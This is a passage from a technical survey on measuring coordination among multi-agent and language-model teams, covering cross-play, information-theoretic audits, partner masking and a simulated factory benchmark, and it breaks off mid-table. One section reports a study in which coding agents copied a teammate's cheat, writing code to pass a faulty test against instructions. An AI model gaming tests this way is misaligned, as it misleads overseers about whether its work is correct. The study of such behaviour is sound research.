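For SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues made the battles less predictable. Each episode draws the units at random from three types, so an agent doesn't know in advance which type it will be. Starting positions are also random, with the enemies either mirroring the agents' positions across the map or surrounding them from four diagonals. Sight and attack ranges, which were the same for all units in SMAC, now differ between unit types. With these changes, open-loop training failed to produce a good policy on any map, including those where MAPPO and QMIX both won often.

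Random starts force an agent to look at the battlefield, but not to rely on what its teammates see. In SMAC, every unit had a sight range of nine and a shooting range of six, so it could see every enemy it could attack. Units standing close together also saw much the same things.

Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent observes something relevant to another agent's current or future actions, and the other agent doesn't already know it and can't infer it from its own observations. Facts that no agent can discover don't count, because they cannot help the team.

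An extension of SMACv2 is designed to require interaction by restricting which agents can see each enemy. The first agent to spot an enemy continues to see it as normal. For each of the others, a single random draw with probability *p* determines whether it can see that enemy at any point in the episode. Ellis and colleagues recommend *p* = 0, so that only one agent can see each enemy. There is no message channel, so the others have to infer the enemy's position from their teammates' actions. The two algorithms tested came close to solving some of the maps with *p* = 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates with *p* = 0.

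The extension worked only after Ellis and colleagues removed the list of legal actions that SMAC gave each agent. Attacking an enemy was legal only within range, so the list could reveal an enemy the agent was not supposed to see. While agents had the list, *p* made little difference. Harnesses for language models often put the legal actions in the prompt, which could leak hidden facts in the same way.

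### Agents that cannot see or hear one another

Varying the value of the cargo can make private information matter on the bridge too. Suppose each carrier has an even chance of holding urgent cargo, independently of the other, and sees only its own cargo. Urgent cargo is worth 3 if it crosses in the first step and nothing later. Ordinary cargo is worth 1 in either step. The score is now the total value delivered.

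With a fixed order, A always crosses first, and its cargo is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 on average. B crosses second, and its cargo is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 on average. The average total is 2.5.

No plan without messages scores higher. In the first step, a carrier has four possible rules: always go, always wait, go only with urgent cargo, or go only with ordinary cargo. The table gives the expected score for every pair of rules when both carriers play the second step optimally.

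| | Always go | Always wait | Go if urgent | Go if ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always go** | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| **Always wait** | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| **Go if urgent** | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| **Go if ordinary** | 1.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

A natural rule is that each carrier goes only if its cargo is urgent. If both cargoes are urgent, the carriers block each other and deliver nothing of value. If just one is urgent, its carrier crosses first and the other follows, for a total value of 3 + 1 = 4. If both are ordinary, both carriers wait, and only one can cross in the second step, for a value of 1. The average is (0 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. Choosing rules at random cannot help, because it only averages entries in the table.

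If the carriers can tell each other what they hold, an urgent load always goes first. Two urgent loads are then worth 3 + 0 = 3, one of each is worth 3 + 1 = 4, and two ordinary loads are worth 1 + 1 = 2. The average is (3 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 3.25.

A team that reliably averages above 2.5 must therefore have exchanged information. A team that averages 2.5 or less may have done so without communicating, because the best silent plan is a fixed sequence of actions that ignores even the carrier's own cargo. Private information rules out a script only if the agents also have some way to pass it on in time.

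To run the test on an existing benchmark, the designer first removes the messages, then hides teammates' positions and past actions, and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. On ALEM's hardest setting, Tessera and colleagues removed only the messages. The coordination score of Gemini 3.1 Pro teams fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent, while their score on ordinary tasks fell from 13.8 to 11.6. For Gemma 4 31B, the coordination score fell from 8.8 to 3.8 per cent and the ordinary score rose slightly. A benchmark passes when the loss falls mainly on the tasks that are supposed to require joint action, as it does here.

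An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the task may not require communication or the agents may be failing to use a helpful channel. Carriers that keep to a fixed order score 2.5 with or without messages, although a better score of 0.75 is possible. To tell these cases apart, a designer needs a reference policy known to use the messages well.

### Conventions and unfamiliar partners

The last shortcut is a convention, an arbitrary rule that works because all the agents already follow it. Agents that train together can settle on one without anyone noticing. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents may learn that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card", an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023).

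Cross-play exposes such rules by pairing agents from teams that trained separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard formula for two-player games. If π and ρ are two teams, and *J*(π₁, ρ₂) is the expected score when player 1 comes from π and player 2 from ρ, then

XP(π, ρ) = ½ [*J*(π₁, ρ₂) + *J*(ρ₁, π₂)].

In self-play, π and ρ are the same team. A large gap between average self-play and average cross-play suggests that the agents depend on habits specific to their own team.

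Suppose that half of all teams on the plain bridge learn "A first" as a fixed script and half learn "B first". Every team scores 2 with itself. When carriers with different scripts are paired, they go at the same time and wait at the same time, so nobody crosses. Average cross-play is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.0, no better than random play. In Hanabi, where the maximum is 25, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports a model that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with partners that differed only in their random training seed. Other-Play is a training method meant to prevent arbitrary conventions, but it doesn't always succeed. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that, with three players, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play.

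Incompetent agents also do badly with strangers, so Wolski and colleagues first discarded any version of the training code whose agents scored poorly when paired with themselves, which removed 11 of 22 versions. They then checked whether agents trained with different random seeds differ enough to stand in for agents from independent developers. Other-Play agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version of the code and 4.85 with partners from other versions. These similar scores suggest that different seeds are an adequate substitute, at least for the one method and one game tested.

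A gap between scores with familiar and new partners can also arise for reasons unrelated to conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, Bob can work out which animal she saw from whether an odd- or even-numbered light comes on. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners because they had only seen the few lights used by the Alice they trained with.

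Gessler and colleagues suspected that the original Overcooked had the same problem. They let separately trained agents play together, saved every tenth state, and used those states as starting points for more self-play. No agent trained with a partner from another team. In one kitchen, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8, and in another from 104 to 44. They conclude that most of the difficulty came from unfamiliar states. That conclusion seems a little strong for a third kitchen, where the gap fell only from 118 to 71.

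Their redesign gives the cooks something to communicate. Each cook sees only its surroundings, the recipe changes, and the sign that displays it is visible only from nearby. In some kitchens, a cook can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner. In others there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a signalling system as they go. A third group offers neither, and a cook has to infer the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot. Experience of unfamiliar states was no longer enough, as the first two kinds of kitchen show:

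| Agents | Button: self-play | Button: cross-play | Feedback: self-play | Feedback: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | −55 | 145 | −81 |
| Self-play from varied states | 156 | −17 | 161 | −55 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 | 35 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 138 | 137 | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, writing code | 134 | 134 | 174 | 172 |

Fictitious co-play trains an agent against a collection of other agents. The gap between its two scores is small mostly because the agent scores badly with every partner, which is a good reason to report both scores and not just the difference.

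The last two rows come from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). Each language model had two hours to write a program that would play well with unknown partners, and could test the program only against copies of itself. Separate runs shared no results and had differently worded prompts. The programs beat every earlier method in cross-play on all six OvercookedV2 kitchens, so the benchmark, unsolved in 2025, no longer is. Memorised solutions probably don't explain this, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the kitchens.

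The result also supersedes part of *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, in which models of the GPT-5.2 generation picked arbitrary conventions and then described them as "natural". But instructions matter: when Chirra and colleagues asked for the best self-play score instead, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap. A benchmark should therefore state what the agents knew about their partners.

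Cross-play between runs of one method is still a lenient test. Chirra and colleagues call good cross-play scores necessary but not sufficient. Hanabi agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which limits how agents may interpret each other's past moves, scored 24.12 with themselves and 23.76 with agents from other runs, but 5.19 with a bot that follows conventions human players use.

Melting Pot includes unfamiliar agents as part of the benchmark. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the physical environment, called the substrate, from a background population of pretrained agents. Each of the more than 80 test scenarios combines a substrate with a background population. The agents under test may train in the substrate but never meet the background population beforehand. If they do well in training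 and badly in the scenario, the unfamiliar agents are the likely cause, because the substrate hasn't changed.

In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, and the benchmark tests whether a few strangers disrupt them. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to learn the majority's conventions. A third mode, universalisation, fills every position with copies of one agent. A carrier that never gives way does well as a visitor among carriers that let it pass, but two copies of it would block the bridge permanently. Melting Pot also draws the tested agents independently from their population, so training cannot assign one to be A and another to be B, and they have to divide the work once they meet.

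The results depend on who is in the background population. Chirra and colleagues point out that a varied set of unseen partners may not resemble the partners an agent will actually meet, so they used bots based on human play. Mixing language models is easier. In ALEM, a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B scored within 0.1 percentage points of the average of the three single-model teams, so the strongest member didn't lift the others to its level.

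### Why identical agents get in each other's way

Language-model teams often consist of copies of one model, which makes coordination easy when the agents should all do the same thing. On the bridge they should do different things, but two identical carriers that choose without randomness always make the same choice and score 0.

Randomness helps only to a degree. Suppose that the carriers have no names and follow one shared rule, which is to go with probability *p* in the first step. Exactly one crosses with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most ½, when *p* = ½. The other then knows that the bridge is clear and follows, for a total of 2. If neither crosses, both must have made the same choice, so their memories give them no way to tell themselves apart. The best they can do is toss coins again, which is worth ½. The best shared rule therefore scores

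½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25.

This is better than the 1.0 from random play, but far below the 2 that named carriers can reach by agreeing on an order.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a general version. If *N* agents choose independently from the same probabilities over *K* targets, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

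For two carriers choosing between Go and Wait, this gives the same limit of ½. For two agents and eight targets, the limit is 7/8. If the agents have to clear all eight targets in four steps, the limits multiply to 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. A better model or shared prompt cannot raise this limit while the agents' probabilities remain identical.

The test environment DivvyBench reduces each step to choosing a target. An agent takes a competitive target only if the other agent doesn't choose it, while a cooperative target requires both agents to choose it together. With no randomness in the model's output, pairs completed no competitive episodes, even when one agent was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". The labels distinguished the agents but didn't specify which target each should take. More randomness sometimes led the agents to choose different competitive targets, but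 it also made them fail to choose the same cooperative target.

Asking each agent to predict its partner's actions didn't solve the problem either. Compared with a standard prompt, it raised success on competitive tasks from 40.7 to 72.7 per cent but lowered success on cooperative tasks from 96.7 to 86.7 per cent. The predictions were over 90 per cent accurate on cooperative tasks, where the agents hardly needed them, and only about 30 per cent accurate on competitive tasks.

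In Yuan and colleagues' method, also called Theory of Scene, each agent works out whether a target needs one agent or several. It then puts the targets in a standard order and takes the share assigned to its label. Success rose to 99.3 per cent on competitive tasks and 100 per cent on cooperative ones. When Yuan and colleagues hid the record of the partner's past actions, competitive success was still 98.7 per cent. The agents could see which targets remained, but they hardly needed to watch each other. In effect, the prompt had given them a good way to arrive at the same convention.

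### Is a convention a form of coordination?

A fixed order is a sensible way to run a bridge, so treating it as a loophole may seem odd. Drivers who all keep left, for example, coordinate very well without negotiating at every corner. If a team scores 2 because its members share a rule, one could say that the benchmark has measured what it should.

A high self-play score shows that the agents' plans fit together. That may be all the user needs if the team will only ever work with its own members on the same kind of task. But the score doesn't show that the agents worked out those plans themselves, since training or the prompt writer may have supplied them. It also doesn't show what the agents would do if a partner followed a different rule or the usual order stopped making sense.

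A low cross-play score can also be misread as an inability to coordinate. Two careful drivers from countries with opposite rules may crash, even though each coordinates well at home. In Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 when paired with the bot that follows human conventions. When Chirra and colleagues gave the model a written description of those conventions, the average rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. Most of the shortfall therefore came from not knowing the conventions rather than being unable to follow them.

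Benchmarks also can't exclude conventions. Even the 3.25 plan for the cargo bridge needs one, because two carriers with the same kind of cargo still have to settle who goes first. But a designer can make sure that the best convention without communication scores clearly lower than the best plan with it, and publish both scores. These are 2.5 and 3.25 on the cargo bridge. On the plain bridge both are 2, so no score there could show that the carriers had communicated.

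## Measuring whether agents respond to one another

On the cargo bridge, any team that reliably averages above 2.5 must have exchanged information. Few environments are small enough for a designer to work out such a threshold, so an evaluator usually has to examine the agents' behavior as well as their scores. The evaluator can record their play and check whether each agent's actions depend statistically on what the others do. The evaluator can also change what an agent sees of its partner, or replace the partner, and observe the effect.

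### Measures of dependence

The statistical approach uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

The entropy *H*(*X*) measures uncertainty about *X* in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains after learning *Y*, and the mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the difference, *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*). It is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent. The conditional mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) is how much *Y* adds to what *Z* already tells us about *X*. For example, two drivers who stop at the same red light have correlated actions, but knowing one driver's action doesn't help predict the other's if we can see the light.

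Tessera and colleagues defined several measures of this kind for their audit of 37 scenarios. In the formulas below, *a*ᵢ and *o*ᵢ are agent *i*'s action and observation at the current step, and *h*ᵢ is its history of observations and actions at all earlier steps.

- Memory gain, *J*(agents with memory) − *J*(agents without memory), is how much more a team scores when its agents can remember earlier steps.
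- History-action relevance, *I*(*h*ᵢ; *a*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ), is how much an agent's history helps to predict its action, beyond what it sees now.
- Private information flow, *I*(*h*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ; *a*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ, *o*ⱼ), is how much agent *i*'s history and observation help to predict agent *j*'s action, beyond *j*'s own history and observation.
- Action-action coupling, *I*(*a*ᵢ; *a*ⱼ | *o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ), is how much two simultaneous actions reveal about each other, beyond what both agents see.
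- Directed action information is the average over all steps of *I*(*h*ᵢ; *a*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ), or how much *i*'s past helps to predict *j*'s next action, beyond *j*'s own past.

Each information measure is divided by the uncertainty about the action before the extra information is known. A value of 0 means that the extra information doesn't help predict the action, and 1 means that it makes the action fully predictable.

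Private information flow resembles directed action information, but only the former takes *j*'s current observation into account. Suppose *i* picks up the only knife, and *j* sees this and goes to wash plates instead. Directed action information detects the influence because *i*'s past predicts what *j* does. Private information flow does not detect it because *j*'s observation already explains the choice.

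Three small tasks, in which agents are dots on a plane, show how the measures vary with the environment. Directed action information was highest, at more than 0.15, in a task where a stationary speaker knows the goal and has to guide a listener using a narrow message channel. History-action relevance and private information flow were highest in a task where agents have to cover different landmarks without sending messages. All three measures were low in the third task, where each agent sees the other's goal and has a wide message channel. The algorithm was the same each time, so the differences come from what the agents could see and say.

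### The shuffled-data baseline

Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high when data are scarce. If every history in a record occurs only once, any action looks perfectly predictable from the history, even if the agent chose it by tossing a coin.

To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffle each agent's actions within each episode. An agent still takes each action as often as before, but the actions no longer line up with its observations, its history or its partners. They recompute each measure on the shuffled data and count a result as meaningful only if the real value is higher than the average shuffled value.

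There are four decision rules. Agents benefit from memory if the memory gain is statistically significant and history-action relevance is above its baseline. The significance test compares pairs of runs that share a random seed, scenario and algorithm. Information about teammates helps to predict actions if private information flow is above its baseline. Agents coordinate simultaneously if action-action coupling is above its baseline, and over time if directed action information is above its baseline.

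For each scenario, the audit takes the highest value from any agent under any training method. A "no" is fairly strong evidence because no agent showed the property under any method, but a "yes" is weaker. If the agents in a scenario were independent, and each of four training methods had an even chance of scoring above its shuffled average, at least one would do so with probability 1 − (½)⁴, or about 94 per cent. The real chance must be lower, because many scenarios failed at least one test, but the rule is still lenient.

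### What the audit found

Tessera and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, MAPPO and a simpler variant, IPPO, in which each agent learns without a shared view of the whole state. They ran each algorithm with and without memory, using 10 random seeds for each version. The scenarios came from the dot-world tasks, StarCraft-style battles, simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents, Hanabi and both versions of Overcooked. The table shows how many scenarios passed each test.

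| Environment | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Simultaneous coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-world tasks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Battles, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Battles, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robots | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
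| All | 37 | 16 (43%) | 26 (70%) | 24 (65%) | 30 (81%) |

Only the dot-world tasks passed every test in every scenario. Simultaneous coupling and influence over time often did not occur together, and 10 scenarios showed influence over time but no simultaneous coupling.

The two versions of Overcooked offer a check on the measures. Both cooks see the whole kitchen in the original, while OvercookedV2 hides information from them, so private information flow should be higher in OvercookedV2. It was above its baseline in 20 per cent of the original kitchens and 82 per cent of the OvercookedV2 kitchens. This comparison favours OvercookedV2, because the audit used only IPPO on the original game, which gave the OvercookedV2 kitchens twice as many chances to exceed the baseline. But private information flow is still higher in OvercookedV2 when the algorithm is the same. For IPPO without memory, it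 averages about 0.04 in the five original kitchens, 0.06 in the OvercookedV2 versions of those kitchens, and 0.09 in the six kitchens that appear only in OvercookedV2.

SMACv2 was also meant to make agents in the battles rely on what their teammates see, but the same share of original and SMACv2-style maps, 67 per cent, passed the test for private information flow. Tessera and colleagues suggest that information already flowed between agents in several original maps and that the redesign may not have added much, which would fit with the limits of random starts. But the SMACv2-style figure comes from only three maps, so one different result would have changed it to 33 or 100 per cent.

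An environment can also pass the test when the effect is very small. All five original Overcooked kitchens count as having simultaneous coordination, but the estimates are between 0.01 and 0.02, so knowing one cook's action removes at most about 2 per cent of the remaining uncertainty about the other's.

### The same measures in ALEM

In ALEM, Tessera and colleagues used these measures to check whether the coordination mechanics changed how agents behave. They trained agents in four settings, each with more structure than the one before, and reported the average over random seeds:

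| Setting | History-action relevance | Private information flow | Action-action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.355 | – | – | – |
| Several agents | 0.372 | 0.314 | 0.017 | 0.319 |
| Several agents with soft specialisation | 0.437 | 0.384 | 0.032 | 0.406 |
| Full ALEM, Easy | 0.641 | 0.609 | 0.061 | 0.613 |

Every measure rises from one setting to the next. The increases from soft specialisation may be noise, because they are small compared with the variation between seeds (the standard deviation in that setting is over 0.12 for three of the four measures). Adding the coordination tasks makes a larger difference and roughly doubles action-action coupling.

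These measures are better for comparing versions of one game than for giving a yes-or-no verdict, because errors in the estimates are likely to be similar across versions. Tessera and colleagues go a little further than their results when they conclude that the mechanics require real dependence between agents. Their results show only that trained agents behaved more dependently when the mechanics were present.

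### Perfect coordination with zero mutual information

The plain bridge shows how badly a measure of dependence can mislead. The table compares five rules the two carriers can use to choose in the first step. In the second step, teams whose rule sends one carrier at a time send the other carrier, and the remaining teams repeat their rule. A "hidden" coin, such as a shared random seed, is known to both carriers but doesn't appear in their recorded observations.

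| Rule | Go, Go | Go, Wait | Wait, Go | Wait, Wait | Mutual information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 2 |
| Hidden shared coin picks who goes first | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 bit | 2 |
| Each carrier tosses its own coin | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 bits | 1 |
| Both always go | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Hidden shared coin makes both do the same | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 bit | 0 |

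With a fixed order, the only joint action has probability 1, and so does each carrier's own action. The formula gives 1 × log₂ [1 / (1 × 1)] = 0. B's action is already certain, so learning what A did cannot make it more predictable. When the hidden coin picks who goes first, each of the two joint actions has probability ½, while independent carriers would produce each with probability ¼. The formula then gives 2 × ½ × log₂ (½ / ¼) = 1 bit.

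A perfect team can therefore have the same mutual information as two carriers that ignore each other, and a team that never gets anyone across can have the maximum. If a traffic light that both carriers could see replaced the coin, action-action coupling would fall to zero even for a team that used the light well, because the measure conditions on what the agents observe. When the carriers always cross in the same order, the normalised version is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The audit had this problem with some of the robots, whose actions hardly varied.

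Pooling data from different steps can reverse the result. In an episode with a fixed order, the carriers play (Go, Wait) and then (Wait, Go). If the two steps are pooled, each pair appears half the time and the mutual information is 1 bit. Conditioning on who has crossed brings it back to zero.

Directed action information is better at detecting agents that react. The carriers without names average 1.25 by tossing coins until one of them crosses and the other can follow. A's first action helps predict B's second action, so directed action information is about 0.16 bits per step. Carriers that use the fixed order score 2, but their directed action information is zero. These measures can detect some forms of responding, but they can miss perfect coordination.

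*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) reports a similar result from a game in which three pursuers chase an evader. Grupen measured the mutual information between one pursuer's action and another's next action. Pursuers that could see each other learned to catch an evader moving at twice their speed, and their mutual information reached 0.375 bits. Pursuers on another team learned without seeing each other and settled into fixed roles, each approaching from its own angle. Those roles let them catch evaders that were too fast for pursuers acting independently, but their mutual information never rose above 0.15 bits.

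The opposite error, measuring coordination where there was none, also occurred. Pursuers that chased the evader in a straight line and ignored each other had slightly more mutual information when they were slow. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021), which describes the same game, calls this "phantom coordination". The slow pursuers could not catch the evader, but because they all headed for it, they formed a triangle around it for 60 steps and looked organised.

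### Other limits of the measures

All these measures describe the agents that played, not the environment, so better agents might produce a different profile in the same scenario. Hanabi players have to work with hints about cards they cannot see, but the game failed the audit's memory test because the two algorithms didn't learn to use memory well there. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents with memory had a median score 220 points lower than agents without it, so the memory gain also reflects how hard it is to train a larger network.

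The measures are also correlational. Suppose agent A sees a storm one step before agent B, and each takes shelter on seeing it. A's past then predicts B's next action, though neither has affected the other. Tessera and colleagues describe a positive result for directed action information as "genuine causal influence" in their decision rule, but elsewhere acknowledge that their measures capture statistical dependence, not causation.

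Finally, shuffling doesn't remove all the bias in the estimates. An agent without memory chooses its action from its current observation alone, so its true history-action relevance is zero. In the Overcooked kitchen Coordination Ring, the estimate for such agents was 0.17, higher than the 0.09 for agents with memory. The shuffled data are a poor match here because shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's action and its current observation.

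Private information flow has a related problem. An agent can act only on its own history, its current observation and its own random choices. If an estimator had the agent's complete history and observation, a partner's record could not improve its prediction of the agent's action, unless the agents shared a hidden source of randomness or a channel missing from the record. So a positive value probably means that the estimator had only a rough version of the agent's own record, and that the partner's record filled some of the gaps. This may be why one original Overcooked kitchen passed the test even though its cooks have no private view of the kitchen. Partners' records fill more gaps when partners see different things, so the measure can still reveal differences between environments. But a positive value doesn't prove that an agent acted on its partner's information.

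### Masking or replacing a partner

Interventions avoid many of these problems. The evaluator changes one thing about a partner, leaves everything else alone, and compares the scores:

effect = *J*(normal play) − *J*(play with the change).

The bridge shows why it helps to use more than one intervention. Suppose the carriers always cross in the order "A first". If the evaluator hides from B whether A has crossed, the score stays at 2, so B was not responding to A. If the evaluator replaces A with a carrier that has learned "B first", the score falls to 0, as in cross-play. The team therefore relies on A keeping to the plan, even though B does not respond to A. On the bridge with private planks, hiding a carrier or replacing it with another that uses its own plank does not change the score. Together, the two interventions distinguish agents that rely on a working convention from agents that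 don't need each other, which mutual information could not do.

Masking is harder when agents are neural networks, because information about a partner may be spread through the whole input. Grupen dealt with this by training agents to first estimate quantities that people can understand, such as where the partner is, which way it faces and whether it is carrying soup. The agents then choose their actions from these estimates alone, so an evaluator can overwrite all of an agent's estimates about its partner without changing its other estimates.

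He trained 10 sets of agents in a cooking game similar to Overcooked. One kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so the cooks could work together or separately. In one pair, one cook took tomatoes to the pot while the other carried the dishes. Overwriting their estimates about each other made the reward collapse. Another pair worked independently on opposite sides of the same kitchen, and the same change did no harm. An evaluator couldn't have determined which strategy a team was using by examining the kitchen alone.

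Overwriting one estimate at a time showed that the cooperating cooks relied only on their estimate of which direction the partner was facing. When Grupen trained new agents without that estimate, they came to rely on whether the partner was carrying soup. He also overwrote agents' estimates about themselves to look for freeloaders. If an agent contributes to the team, disabling it in this way should lower the reward. In one pair, a cook hardly moved, and disabling it did not change the reward.

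However, reward can also drop because the new input is unlike anything the agent met in training, even if the agent didn't need the missing information. Grupen checked for this by replacing the direction with values that occur in normal play as well as values that don't, and got consistent results. Evaluators can generally reduce the risk by replacing the missing information with a partner's real behaviour from another episode instead of zeros.

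Indirect effects are harder to rule out. In a game where fruit grows only if someone cleans a river, overwriting one agent's estimates also lowered a second agent's reward. The first agent had been following a third, which did the cleaning. Without accurate estimates, the first agent wandered and got in the second agent's way. The resulting drop in reward could be mistaken for evidence that the first two agents were coordinating.

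Statistics can help an evaluator choose what to mask. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) divide a team into two groups, *G*₁ and *G*₂. They split the influence of *G*₂'s actions on *G*₁ into two parts: how much those actions change what *G*₁ sees next, and how closely the two groups' simultaneous actions match. They then hide the parts of *G*₁'s observations that depend most on *G*₂'s actions. In a StarCraft example, these were the parts that show teammates. Lee and colleagues use the masks to train agents to cope when coordination breaks down, but an evaluator could use them as a test.

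### Changing only what a teammate appears to have done

Interventions are easier with language-model agents, because what an agent sees of a teammate is often text that a researcher can edit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used such edits to study how cheating spreads, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

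Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent would fail the test or report it. Agents in a team could also open a file that showed their teammates' latest code and, usually, whether an automatic check had accepted each submission.

After seeing an accepted cheat from a teammate, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. When teams produce their own files, such a gap does not prove influence. Teammates work on the same problem, and if it is easy to cheat on, many may cheat whatever they see. Vaid therefore also wrote the teammate's files himself, using code from an agent that had cheated, and changed one feature at a time. This fixed the teammate's behaviour, so the agent being tested could not influence it.

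| Change to what the agent sees | Model | Cheated without the change | Cheated with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat added | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat added | GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| One accepted cheat added | GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| Note that an audit reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
| Cheat shown as the agent's own earlier attempt, not a teammate's | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 86% |
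| Message from the cheater recommending the cheat | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 63% |
| Warning from an honest teammate | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 21% |

The agents responded to both the code they saw and its label. The odds of copying the cheat were about 22 times higher when it was labeled as accepted than when it was labeled as rejected, labeled as accepted but later reversed, or not labeled. But most agents also copied the cheat when it appeared to be their own earlier work. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from seeing code that passes, and less from a teammate having written it. An experiment that only added or removed the teammate could not have separated these explanations.

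The effect of one change can also depend on what else the agent sees. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did when it was marked as accepted.

Vaid traced one apparent team effect to a sentence in the team instructions which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 33 per cent in the first round of team play, when the file was still empty and there was no teammate's work to copy. When lone agents received the sentence about visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents in a team had an empty file and did not receive that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

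Responding to a teammate is not always desirable. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. It would correctly score zero on a measure of how much a teammate's cheating affected its own. A benchmark should therefore include both changes that a good agent should respond to and changes it should ignore. On the cargo bridge, a carrier with an ordinary load should wait when it learns that its partner's load is urgent, but the colour of the partner's load should not affect its behaviour.

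## Keeping the environment identical while the protocol changes

Once an environment requires interaction, an evaluator can test which protocol helps the agents most. The basic control is to change only the protocol and give every arm the same states, outside events, transition rules, jobs and budgets.

An evaluator can easily break this control by accident, for example when comparing simultaneous moves on the bridge with taking turns. One way to add turns is to let A choose first, show its choice to B, and then send both choices to the simulator together. Two carriers that always choose Go still block each other and score 0. Another way is to have the simulator carry out A's move before B chooses. The same two carriers then both cross and score 2. The second version changes the transition function as well as the protocol, so the higher score is not evidence that taking turns helps.

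### One decision cycle in a simulated factory

Wang and colleagues built DESBench, their simulated factory, around this control. The factory has three levels of agent: a Plant agent at the top, Area agents below it, and Cell agents that each run a group of machines. The main version has five Areas and twelve Cells, and each of ten jobs has to go through four stages. The simulator has no fixed time step. It moves from one event to the next, and each decision cycle has four parts:

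1. The event engine advances the clock to the next event, such as a new job, a breakdown or a finished repair. It updates the machines, queues, transport and energy accounts, and may process several events before anyone has to make a decision.
2. The interpreter takes the new events, along with any new messages, commitments or rejections between agents. It applies the protocol's rules to determine which agents must act and what extra information each one gets.
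3. Each of those agents receives its local observation, the extra information and a numbered list of legal actions. It replies with one number.
4. The runtime checks that the action is legal, applies it to the state and returns control to the event engine. If the reply is not legal, a simple fallback rule chooses instead, and the runtime records this.

For example, a Plant agent choosing an Area for a job sees how many jobs are active and how many are waiting in each Area, and how much energy each Area has used. It doesn't see the simulator's list of upcoming events.

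The protocol affects who acts, what they learn and what they may do, but every arm runs the same event engine code. For instance, if the next Cell's buffer is full, the engine holds the job in a blocked queue under every protocol. Wang and colleagues also use the same instruction and message format for all models and set the models to give deterministic output. The models must reply without written reasoning, so the results might differ for agents that can think before they act.

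### Four protocols on one factory floor

DESBench compares four protocols:

| Protocol | Who assigns the work | What a Cell may do | If an assignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | The Plant picks a Cell directly | Accept | The Plant picks again |
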